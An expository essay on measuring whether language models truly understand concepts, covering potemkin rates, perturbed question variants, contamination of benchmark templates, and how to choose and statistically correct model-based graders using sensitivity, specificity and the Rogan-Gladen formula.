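All of these problems would matter less if people had attempted the same tasks, since a flawed task would trip them up as well. There is no such comparison, only a selection of striking failures. One model defined a slant rhyme correctly, as two words that sound similar without fully rhyming, and then offered "glow" and "leather". GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third, but could not name a possible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. (Anything between 5 and 9 will do.)

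These examples don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers picked them for their strangeness. A more ordinary mistake, such as misjudging whether an anxious boyfriend is showing naive cynicism, counts just as much towards the 0.55.

### Adding applications to the keystone

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition is too easy a keystone. In a simulation, they counted a model as passing only if it gave a correct definition and *k* correct classifications. They then calculated how often a passing model showed "concept understanding", which they define by its answers to ten further classification questions. Averaged over concepts, the value rose from 0.19 when no classifications were required to 0.40 when four were. They call this a modest gain and conclude that a stricter keystone would not remove the problem.

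Those values are less alarming than they look, because they measure how often a model gets all ten questions right. The description doesn't quite say this, but we can infer it from the results. The models classified 72.5% of the examples correctly, so an average over the ten questions would start near 0.7, not at 0.19. If every question had the same 72.5% chance of a correct answer, a model would get all ten right only 4% of the time. But some concepts are much easier than others, and a model that nearly always classifies those correctly raises the average, so 0.19 is plausible.

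That is a very demanding criterion. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per question | Chance of ten out of ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model with 90% accuracy, or a psychologist who agreed with the majority label on 90% of the Reddit posts, would therefore count as understanding a concept only about a third of the time. Reading the table in reverse, from score to accuracy, makes the effect of the larger keystone easier to judge. A model with the same accuracy on every concept would need to answer 85% of questions correctly to reach 0.19 and 91% to reach 0.40, so its error rate would fall from about 15% to 9%.

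The larger keystone helps by filtering out cases where a model is weak on a concept, since it will probably miss at least one of the four extra questions. The cases that remain are mostly ones where the model was already strong. Some weak cases still get through, because a model that guesses will answer four yes-or-no questions correctly one time in 16. The benchmark also had only ten classification questions for each literary or game theory concept, too few to provide four for the keystone and ten more for the test. The curve therefore shows what the observed accuracies imply under the simulation's assumptions. Testing how models that pass a longer keystone behave would require new questions.

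### True and false cases

The data for this benchmark are public, but nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models. Research on related tasks suggests that newer models still perform unevenly when tested on the same material in different ways. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether a given answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one set of problems, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap on programming problems, but GPT-5.1's gap almost disappeared in another condition. This comparison doesn't start from a correct definition, so it doesn't directly measure potemkin rates, but it does support giving models more than one kind of task.

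*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, July 2026) is a larger study that tests only classification. The researchers asked models whether definitions were correct, using 4,618 genuine definitions from an international standard and a false version of each, generated by a program. In 2,678 cases the program deleted a qualifying phrase. For example, in the standard's definition of "demand paging", pages of data move from auxiliary storage to main storage only when needed, and the false version omits "to main storage". In the other 1,940 cases the program replaced words with related but wrong ones, such as "relation" for "terms".

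Ejaz and colleagues expected models to accept nearly all the genuine definitions, which the models had probably seen in training, and to fail to spot many of the false ones. Most models did the opposite. In the table, the last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Genuine definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% | 0.99 |
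| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66.1% | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.7% | 1.33 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61.3% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected nearly every definition, true or false, so an evaluator who tested it only on the false ones would have concluded that it understood the terminology almost perfectly. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score even higher on the false definitions, at 100%, and would average 50% overall.

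The average is a fair summary if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but it mixes two things: how well a model can tell good definitions from bad ones, and how readily it accepts a definition. Psychologists separate them with a measure called *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of true cases accepted) + *z*(share of false cases rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Guessing gives 0, however often the guesser says yes. Opus 4.6 has the best average, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Gemini both have a higher *d*′. They may be better at telling the definitions apart and simply apply a stricter standard. Since *d*′ rests on its own assumptions about how judgments vary, the safest course is to report both original rates.

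The models' explanations support this reading for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 cases in which it rejected a genuine definition and found its criticism accurate but too strict in 62% of them. Opus 4.6 was too lenient. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a false definition, it discussed the flaw and then excused it. The other models' reasons for rejecting genuine definitions were mostly wrong or invented.

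The study probably overstates how badly the models understand the terminology. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but none for the term, so a model apparently had to decide whether a phrase was a correct definition without knowing what it was meant to define. A model could reasonably reject it for that reason. Some of the "false" definitions are also debatable. Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of those with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase, and 62 of the 69 false definitions that every model accepted were missing a phrase. Many engineers would probably accept a definition of demand paging that didn't mention where the pages end up.

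Some models are biased towards yes and others towards no, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to all of them. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether stories were consistent. Half of the 1,000 stories contained a character who acted on information they couldn't have had. GPT-4o judged 92% of the sound stories correctly but only 10% of the flawed ones, while Gemini 3 Pro judged 28% of the sound stories and 86% of the flawed ones correctly. Two people, who each answered 50 questions, scored 82% on the sound stories and 70% on the flawed ones. GPT-4o would have looked better than people on a test with only sound stories, as would Gemini 3 Pro on a test with only flawed ones. Averaged across both kinds of story, the people scored 76%, GPT-4o 51% and Gemini 3 Pro 57%.

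That human score also suggests that a task can be harder than it seems to the person who writes it. Yang and colleagues describe the stories as seemingly simple, but a model that got a quarter of them wrong would do about as well as the two people.

In literature and game theory, half of Mancoridis and colleagues' classification examples were true and half were false, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 50%, no better than chance. For the Reddit posts, the mix depended on what the psychologists found, so a model that always gave the same answer could have scored well above or below 50%.

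A good way to write a false case is to take a true one and change only the feature that makes it an instance of the concept. For haikus, an evaluator could take a regular 5-7-5 poem about snow and add one syllable to its second line. The two poems then share their subject, vocabulary and style, so a model can judge both correctly only by attending to the syllables or by luck. Ten such pairs would give only a rough indication for one concept. If a model misjudges 2 of 10 altered poems, its true error rate on such poems could be from about 6% to 51%; with 20 errors in 100, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%. Each altered case also needs a check that it is now false. For a haiku, counting syllables is enough, but a definition with a missing phrase needs to be checked by someone who knows the subject.

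## Repeating the question in altered form

After a model answers a question, an evaluator can ask it again with a small change. This is quicker than writing and checking new tasks, because the evaluator can often generate many variants from a template and calculate the right answers automatically.

Take the question "Ana buys 3 pens at £2 each. How much does she pay?" A model that understands why the answer is £6 should also manage these variants:

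| What changes | Variant | Right answer | Likely reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and wording | Ben purchases 3 pens, which cost £2 apiece. | £6 | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Numbers | Ana buys 4 pens at £3 each. | £12 | It remembers the old answer or makes arithmetic slips |
| An irrelevant fact | Ana buys 3 pens at £2 each. Her brother owns 5 pens. | £6 | It tries to use every number it sees |
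| A condition | Ana buys 3 pens at £2 each, but the shop lets her have one of them free. | £4 | It solves the familiar problem instead of this one |

Changing the names or adding an irrelevant fact should leave the answer at £6, so a model that gives a different answer is reacting to a change that doesn't matter. The free pen should change the answer, so a model that still answers £6 has ignored a relevant fact. Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method.

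A good test includes both changes that affect the answer and changes that don't. If the right answer were £6 in every version, a model that recited it would get full marks.

Both ideas are older than the work on potemkins. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed "contrast sets", in which a dataset's makers slightly edit its test questions, usually so that the right answer changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the grade-school problems in GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, but later work has weakened that conclusion.

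### The same puzzle with different numbers

The largest swings come from a short puzzle. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models that Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

GPT-4 answered four versions of a question about siblings, 60 times each. The versions had different numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4 almost never solved the version with one brother and four sisters, but almost always solved the one with four brothers and one sister. Its average of 48% over the four versions doesn't show this difference.

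Chance can't explain such a gap. If a model fails all of 60 attempts, its true success rate on that version is probably below 5%. However, Nezhurina and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so a slight shift in its output probabilities could turn almost certain success into almost certain failure. They report that other settings gave the same main pattern. The versions also differ in more than their numbers. Two mention the sisters first and only one has a single brother, though neither difference should trouble a person.

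To test whether the models lacked a basic skill, the researchers asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. That answer is also *M* + 1 and requires counting Alice as a girl. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these questions. They could apparently do each step but often failed to work out the family relationships from the brother's perspective.

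Models trained to reason at length did better, but some still had large swings in accuracy. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, but scored 97% on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview were right more than 70% of the time on this and two related puzzles, with only small swings. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini date from January 2025 and o1-preview is older, so these rates don't describe current models.

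Somewhat newer models still lose points when the wording changes, though usually far fewer. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks with typing errors, stray spaces, paraphrases and similar changes. Depending on the type of change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.4 to 6.5 percentage points, and GPT-5 lost 0.8 to 9.3. Some changes deleted small words, which can remove information needed to answer the question, and this may account for part of the loss.

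In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) class such losses as a lack of robustness, meaning that performance looks adequate but is unstable. This is a milder criticism than saying that the model doesn't understand. A model that loses two points to typing errors can still do nearly everything its original score suggested, whereas GPT-4's score on one version of the Alice puzzle did not predict its score on another.

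### Making the familiar answer wrong

If a puzzle is changed so that its well-known solution no longer works, a model that recites that solution will get the answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. In one variant, a man must measure out four litres of water to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly four litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything.

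Eleven models were tested, and the leading ones were reportedly near-perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered versions, o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%. Reasoning at length helped OpenAI's models, with o3 solving 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and GPT-4o solving only three that o3 missed.

A model's wrong answers are often more informative than its score. In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that some of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all three go clockwise, so they cannot collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. An evaluator should record which wrong answer a model gives, because the answer to the original puzzle suggests recall, while a different error may just be bad arithmetic.

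The ant variant is badly worded. Its ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which one model's explanation interpreted as picking a direction at random. A person might well read it the same way. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the only accepted answer is that the dog is bald. Some of the 40% that o3 missed may therefore be due to flaws in the puzzles.

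Another way to alter a multiple-choice question is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 from 81% to 43%. These figures give a minimum for the potemkin rate. Llama answered 55 of the original questions correctly but 29 of the altered ones, so it must have failed the altered version of at least 26 of those 55, or 47%. For R1 the minimum is 6 out of 63, or 10%.

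It's less clear that the models failed because of poor medical reasoning. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, which can be harder than recognising the best one. Like many students, it may also have learned that test writers seldom make this option the right one. Bedi and colleagues tested no doctors, so there is no human score for comparison. A simple control would be to ask for the capital of France, leave Paris out of the options, and see whether the model picks "None of the other answers". If it doesn't, the format is causing at least part of the failure.

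### Averages and all-variants scores

These studies mostly report the average share of variants that a model solves. A stricter score, which can be much lower, gives credit for an item only if the model solves every variant of it.

Suppose a test has 100 items with five variants each, and a model solves 80% of the 500 variants. If its errors are independent, with every variant equally hard, it will solve all five variants of about 33% of the items, since 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If its errors all fall on the same 20 items, it will solve all five variants of the other 80%. (It could even score zero, by getting exactly one variant of each item wrong.)

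How well one correct answer predicts correct answers to other variants of the same item depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose each item has five variants and the model answers 80% of all variants correctly. If its errors all fall on the same items, a model that solves one variant of an item will solve the other four. If its errors are independent, solving one variant doesn't change its chance of solving the other four, which is only 41%.

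In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used both scores. They gave models 684 short Python programs and asked what each would output for its input from a public benchmark and for ten altered inputs. The last column of the table shows what the all-variants score would be if errors were independent and every program were equally hard.

| Model | Original input | Altered inputs, average | All ten altered inputs right | Expected if errors were independent |
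|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2% | 43.3% | 4.4% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9% | 41.8% | 16.8% | under 0.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the original inputs, but GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on 44% of the programs when the inputs changed. Nemotron and Qwen had almost equal averages, but Qwen correctly predicted all ten outputs for nearly four times as many programs. Every model's errors clustered on particular programs, so a correct answer on one input is some evidence that the model will be correct on the next input to the same program.

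GPT-5.2's result should be interpreted cautiously because it depended heavily on the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions to track data types and possible errors, its score on the original inputs fell to 76%, the same as on the altered ones. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark in its usual form and lost that advantage when either the prompt or the input changed. However, the researchers ran all the models on their default settings and could explain only some of GPT-5.2's additional errors.

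Scores that require a model to answer every variant correctly fall as the number of variants grows, so they are comparable only between tests with the same number of variants. They also penalize ordinary careless mistakes heavily, as does the ten-out-of-ten criterion in Mancoridis and colleagues' simulation.

An evaluator can separate random errors from sensitivity to the changes by asking the original question several times. A model that answers it correctly on 90% of attempts will get five in a row right only 59% of the time. An all-variants score of 59% on five variants would then be no evidence that the alterations caused difficulty.

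### Variants that are harder than the original

Changing the numbers in a problem can make the arithmetic harder, even if the method stays the same. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* gives an example from GSM-Symbolic, in which the original problem involves 62 toys but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would do all the sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, but the other templates may not have the same fault.

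Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant difference between originals and variants for only eight. For four of those, the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for the size of the numbers. One of the eight, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably in arithmetic.

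The results for the other 12 models undermine the claim that models in general fail when the numbers change. The changes may still have affected these models, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

### Ambiguous and unsolvable variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops, of up to 65%, after they added a statement that was supposed to be irrelevant. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. These drops are hard to interpret because people rarely mention a number in a maths problem for no reason. If a problem states that some of the apricots on a tree are unusually small, a solver may reasonably wonder whether to leave them out.

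*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added statements were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Across all 945 new questions, scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the added statements to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the models lost no more than two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

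A typical rejected statement was that three of a basketball player's shots were actually worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his total. A statement that a worker had taken unpaid days off in February passed because the question was about a later period.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but a model, GPT-5.5, did the filtering. If it tends to call a statement ambiguous when that statement would mislead it, the filter will remove exactly the questions that models fail. The choice of judge matters, since a second model kept 36% of the statements while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Asking people to solve the questions would be a better check, because a statement that misleads most careful people is a bad test of whether a model understands.

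Some variants have no solution. Evaluators may do this deliberately to see whether the model notices. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models coped fairly well with mild and moderate changes but failed nearly all the questions with an impossible premise. In the most heavily altered group, which included those questions, o4-mini scored 65%, down from 98% on the originals. Reporting such questions separately makes sense because spotting an impossible premise is a different skill from solving a problem. Questions that are impossible by accident, the subject of a dispute over one well-known set of puzzles, make a model look worse than it is.

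### Chance differences and leaked variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it noteworthy that each model's score varied across the 50 sets of variants. Some variation is inevitable. If a model answers each of *n* questions correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Llama 3 8B scored 74% on the 100 original questions, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Its scores on most sets of altered questions should therefore fall within about nine points of 74%, and they ranged from about 69% to 81%. As ICLR Blogposts argues, this spread is no larger than expected from a model that makes occasional errors. The spread therefore adds no information beyond the average score.

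Asking each model more questions would reduce this kind of noise, but it wouldn't help if the variants had leaked into the training data. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice puzzle in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the following month. The model solved all four versions almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did very badly on an unpublished puzzle of the same type that mentioned both Alice and Bob.

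The researchers suspected a leak and tested whether one could produce this pattern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost always failed the Alice puzzle, on examples generated from its template. The model then solved most versions nearly every time, including those about Bob, but still did poorly on the puzzle with both names. A leak could therefore explain Claude's results, though Claude may have improved for other reasons and the new puzzle may be harder for it.

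Changing the numbers in a question prevents a model from passing by recalling a memorised answer, but a model that has learned the question's template can still pass. A safer test uses several templates that require the same reasoning, with at least one kept private until the models have answered it.

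## Choosing a grader and correcting for its mistakes

A potemkin rate counts the answers that a grader marked wrong, so it includes the grader's mistakes. An evaluator can avoid many of these by choosing a suitable grader for each task, and correct for others by measuring how often the grader is wrong.

### Matching the grader to the task

| Task | Suitable grader | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
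| Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions | Exact match | Almost nothing | Can't read an answer in an unexpected format |
| Payoff tables, code | A program | Writing and testing the program once | Rejects a valid answer that the programmer didn't foresee |
| Judgement calls, such as whether a post shows a bias | Experts | Many hours of skilled work | Experts disagree with one another |
| Free text with a known right answer | A model judge with that answer | A small fee per answer, plus human grading to check the judge | Accepts plausible wrong answers or rejects unusual right ones |
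| Free text with many possible right answers | A model judge with a rubric (a list of separate criteria), or experts | The same, plus writing the rubric | Gives good and mediocre answers similar marks |

Even exact matching takes some care, because models don't always answer in the requested format. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a program to find the chosen letter in two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. For 61 of the 1,351 mathematics questions, neither model gave a readable answer in any of five attempts, and Fiedler dropped those questions. Dropping unreadable answers can hide failures, while counting them as wrong confuses bad formatting with misuse of a concept. A person can read them if there are only a few.

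A program works best as a grader when all right answers share a property it can check. In the equilibrium task described earlier, it can test whether Player 2 is indifferent between the two replies, whatever payoffs the model chose. If it compared the payoffs with a stored solution instead, it would reject nearly every right answer. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in exams on Linux commands, where different commands can do the same job. They add that rule-based graders handle partial credit badly, but this matters less for a follow-up question that a model either passes or fails.

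Expert grading takes a lot of time, and experts don't always agree. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, estimate that grading one long exam in a large course takes hundreds of hours. In a computer vision exam with 570 students, two people graded each student's work independently, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The average difference was 0.85 points for one pair of graders and 3.55 for another. It is therefore worth having at least two people grade some of the same answers, since one person's grades alone don't show how reliable they are.

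A model judge is the usual choice when there are too many free-text answers for people to grade. It should be a different model from the one being tested, because judges may favour their own output.

### How well model judges grade

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues that a cheap judge is good enough if it has a rubric describing a correct answer. Lin used two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. These six versions answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then each graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

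Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Agreement between judges, on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference, was 0.880 with both the official answer and the detailed criteria. It was 0.888 without the criteria. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum. When the official answer was missing, the judges did best on questions they could solve themselves.

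The judges, then, mostly needed the official answer. This limits how far the study applies to the many follow-up tasks that have no official answer, such as writing a new haiku. Only three of Lin's questions, all essays, had criteria but no official answer, and the judges gave the six writers' essays almost identical marks. Lin also had no human markers, so the judges could agree with one another and still share a mistake. They did pass a basic check, giving blank answers zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

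In the Linux exam study, three instructors and four models graded 1,200 answers by second-year students. The instructors' agreement with one another was 0.949. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 0.888 agreement with the instructors when it had a rubric and 0.829 when it didn't. The models' figures are slightly inflated because they don't count any constant difference in strictness. All four models did better with a rubric, and the gain was a little larger than the gap between the best and worst model.

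This may conflict with Lin's finding that criteria add nothing once the judge has the official answer. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues write that the judges in the no-rubric condition had no reference answer, but the prompt they print for that condition includes one. If the prompt is accurate, the criteria helped judges that already had the answer; otherwise, the answer alone could explain the improvement.

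Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also noticed a grading error that matters for any test with linked questions. Some students had created a file or folder in one question and correctly used its name in the next. The grading models marked each answer separately and penalised these students because the name didn't match the official solution. The researchers found this by reading individual answers and don't report how common it was. The same error could occur if an evaluator asks a model to design a game and then find its equilibrium. The grader needs to see the model's own game to judge whether the equilibrium is correct.

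Habibullah and colleagues show that model judges can match human graders, but that a small change in the prompt can ruin their accuracy. On the computer vision exam, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human grades by 1.64 points. The two humans differed from each other by 2.61 points, but this comparison slightly favors the model because an average of two grades is a steadier target than one person's grade. In a fairer comparison, the model was still 0.54 points closer to a typical human grader than the two humans were to each other.

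Telling the judges to be harsh raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of the models gave almost every student zero. Two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the damage. One of these, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", by itself made two of three models stop grading properly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 became stricter but remained usable. On a second exam, in machine learning, the instruction to be harsh made ten of the open models worse and seven better, because those seven had previously been too generous.

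An evaluator looking for potemkins may well want a strict judge, since a careless one might accept a haiku with an extra syllable. The harsh instruction may do less damage when the only grades are pass and fail, because there is no partial credit to withhold. But the results are a good reason to test a judge with the exact prompt and type of task it will be used for. Evaluators with many human grades can also train a judge. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples, the models graded both exams about as well as a person or better, and harsh wording barely affected them.

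A simple way to test a judge is to give it answers that are obviously bad. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, had three models rate answers from 0 to 100 after reading a source text. They then shuffled the words in the answers or swapped the source text for an unrelated one. The ratings should have fallen to nearly zero:

| Judge | Average rating, original | Average rating, damaged |
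|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 13.3 |
| Mistral-7b | 62.5 | 55.4 |

These are small, older models, and a few of the damaged answers may still have been right. One of the original answers, for example, was "TRUE, SECTION C", which is understandable in any order. Even so, Mistral's ratings are nearly useless. The test takes minutes to set up, but passing it is only weak evidence that a grader is reliable, because a plausible wrong answer is much harder to reject than scrambled text.

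Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), three model judges regraded 200 free-text answers about medical images that a person had already graded. The judges differed in whether they tended to be too strict or too lenient. A majority vote fixed five of the main judge's mistakes but introduced three new ones, and a net gain of two answers in 200 could easily be due to chance.

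### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. To estimate them, people and the judge grade the same set of answers, called a calibration set. If the judge accepts 90 of the 100 answers people consider right, and rejects 70 of the 100 they consider wrong, the estimates are *q*₁ = 0.90 and *q*₀ = 0.70.

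Many evaluators report only how often the judge agrees with a person, which can be misleading. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts almost everything will look accurate if most of the answers are right.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade 26,160 answers against a strict answer key. A person checked 60 of the grades and agreed with 59 (98.3%). But the judge accepted about 88% of answers, so a sample of 60 would contain only about seven wrong ones. Even if the judge correctly rejected all seven, it could be rejecting as few as 59% of wrong answers overall (the lower 95% confidence bound on its specificity). The check is reassuring about right answers but gives little evidence of how many wrong ones the judge accepted. A better sample would include many more answers that the judge rejected,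 and enough wrong answers that it might have accepted.

The calibration set also contains the human graders' mistakes. If people wrongly mark some good answers as bad, a perfect judge will appear to have a specificity below 100%.

### Correcting the pass rate

Let *θ* be the true share of right answers and *p* the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a right answer with probability *q*₁ and a wrong one with probability 1 − *q*₀, so on average

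*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives

*p* = *θ*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀),

and solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

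For example, suppose a model answers 300 follow-up questions and gets 200 right. Two judges with different habits grade the answers:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *q*₁ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity, *q*₀ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Raw pass rate | 70% | 80% |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.40 / 0.60 = 66.7% | 0.30 / 0.45 = 66.7% |

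The true failure rate is 33.3%, but it would look like 30% with judge A and 20% with judge B. If two teams tested the same model, one with each judge, they might think they had found a real difference.

A raw failure rate can be too high or too low. With judge A, it is too low when fewer than 75% of a model's answers are right, and too high when more than 75% are right. A model that made no mistakes would still have a raw failure rate of 10% with judge A. Low failure rates are therefore especially hard to interpret without a correction.

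The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J* and measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case no correction is possible. The formula can also produce impossible results, such as a corrected pass rate of −17% if judge A accepted only 20% of the answers. A result slightly below 0% or above 100% may be due to chance, but one far outside that range suggests that the calibration set doesn't represent the answers being graded.

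### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has only a sample of follow-up answers and only estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁. If the judge grades *n* follow-up answers, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong answers, the standard error is approximately

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

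With 500 follow-up answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 percentage points for judge A and ±12 for judge B. An evaluator who ignored judge A's mistakes would report 70% ± 4 points. That estimate is slightly wrong, and its interval is much too narrow.

Lee and colleagues recommend a version that works better with small samples. It adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. For a 95% interval, *z* = 1.96 and the adjusted values are:

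- *n*′ = *n* + *z*² and *p*′ = (*np* + *z*²/2)/*n*′
- *m*₀′ = *m*₀ + 2 and *q*₀′ = (*m*₀*q*₀ + 1)/*m*₀′
- *m*₁′ = *m*₁ + 2 and *q*₁′ = (*m*₁*q*₁ + 1)/*m*₁′

Putting these into the correction formula gives *θ*′, and putting all the adjusted values into the standard error formula gives *s*′. The interval is

*θ*′ + *d* ± *zs*′,

where *d* is a small shift:

*d* = 2*z*²[ *θ*′*q*₁′(1 − *q*₁′)/*m*₁′ − (1 − *θ*′)*q*₀′(1 − *q*₀′)/*m*₀′ ].

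Any part of the interval below 0 or above 1 is cut off. In the example, the interval runs from 56% to 78% for judge A and from 54% to 80% for judge B. In simulations with a judge like A, Lee and colleagues found that these intervals contained the model's true pass rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true pass rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

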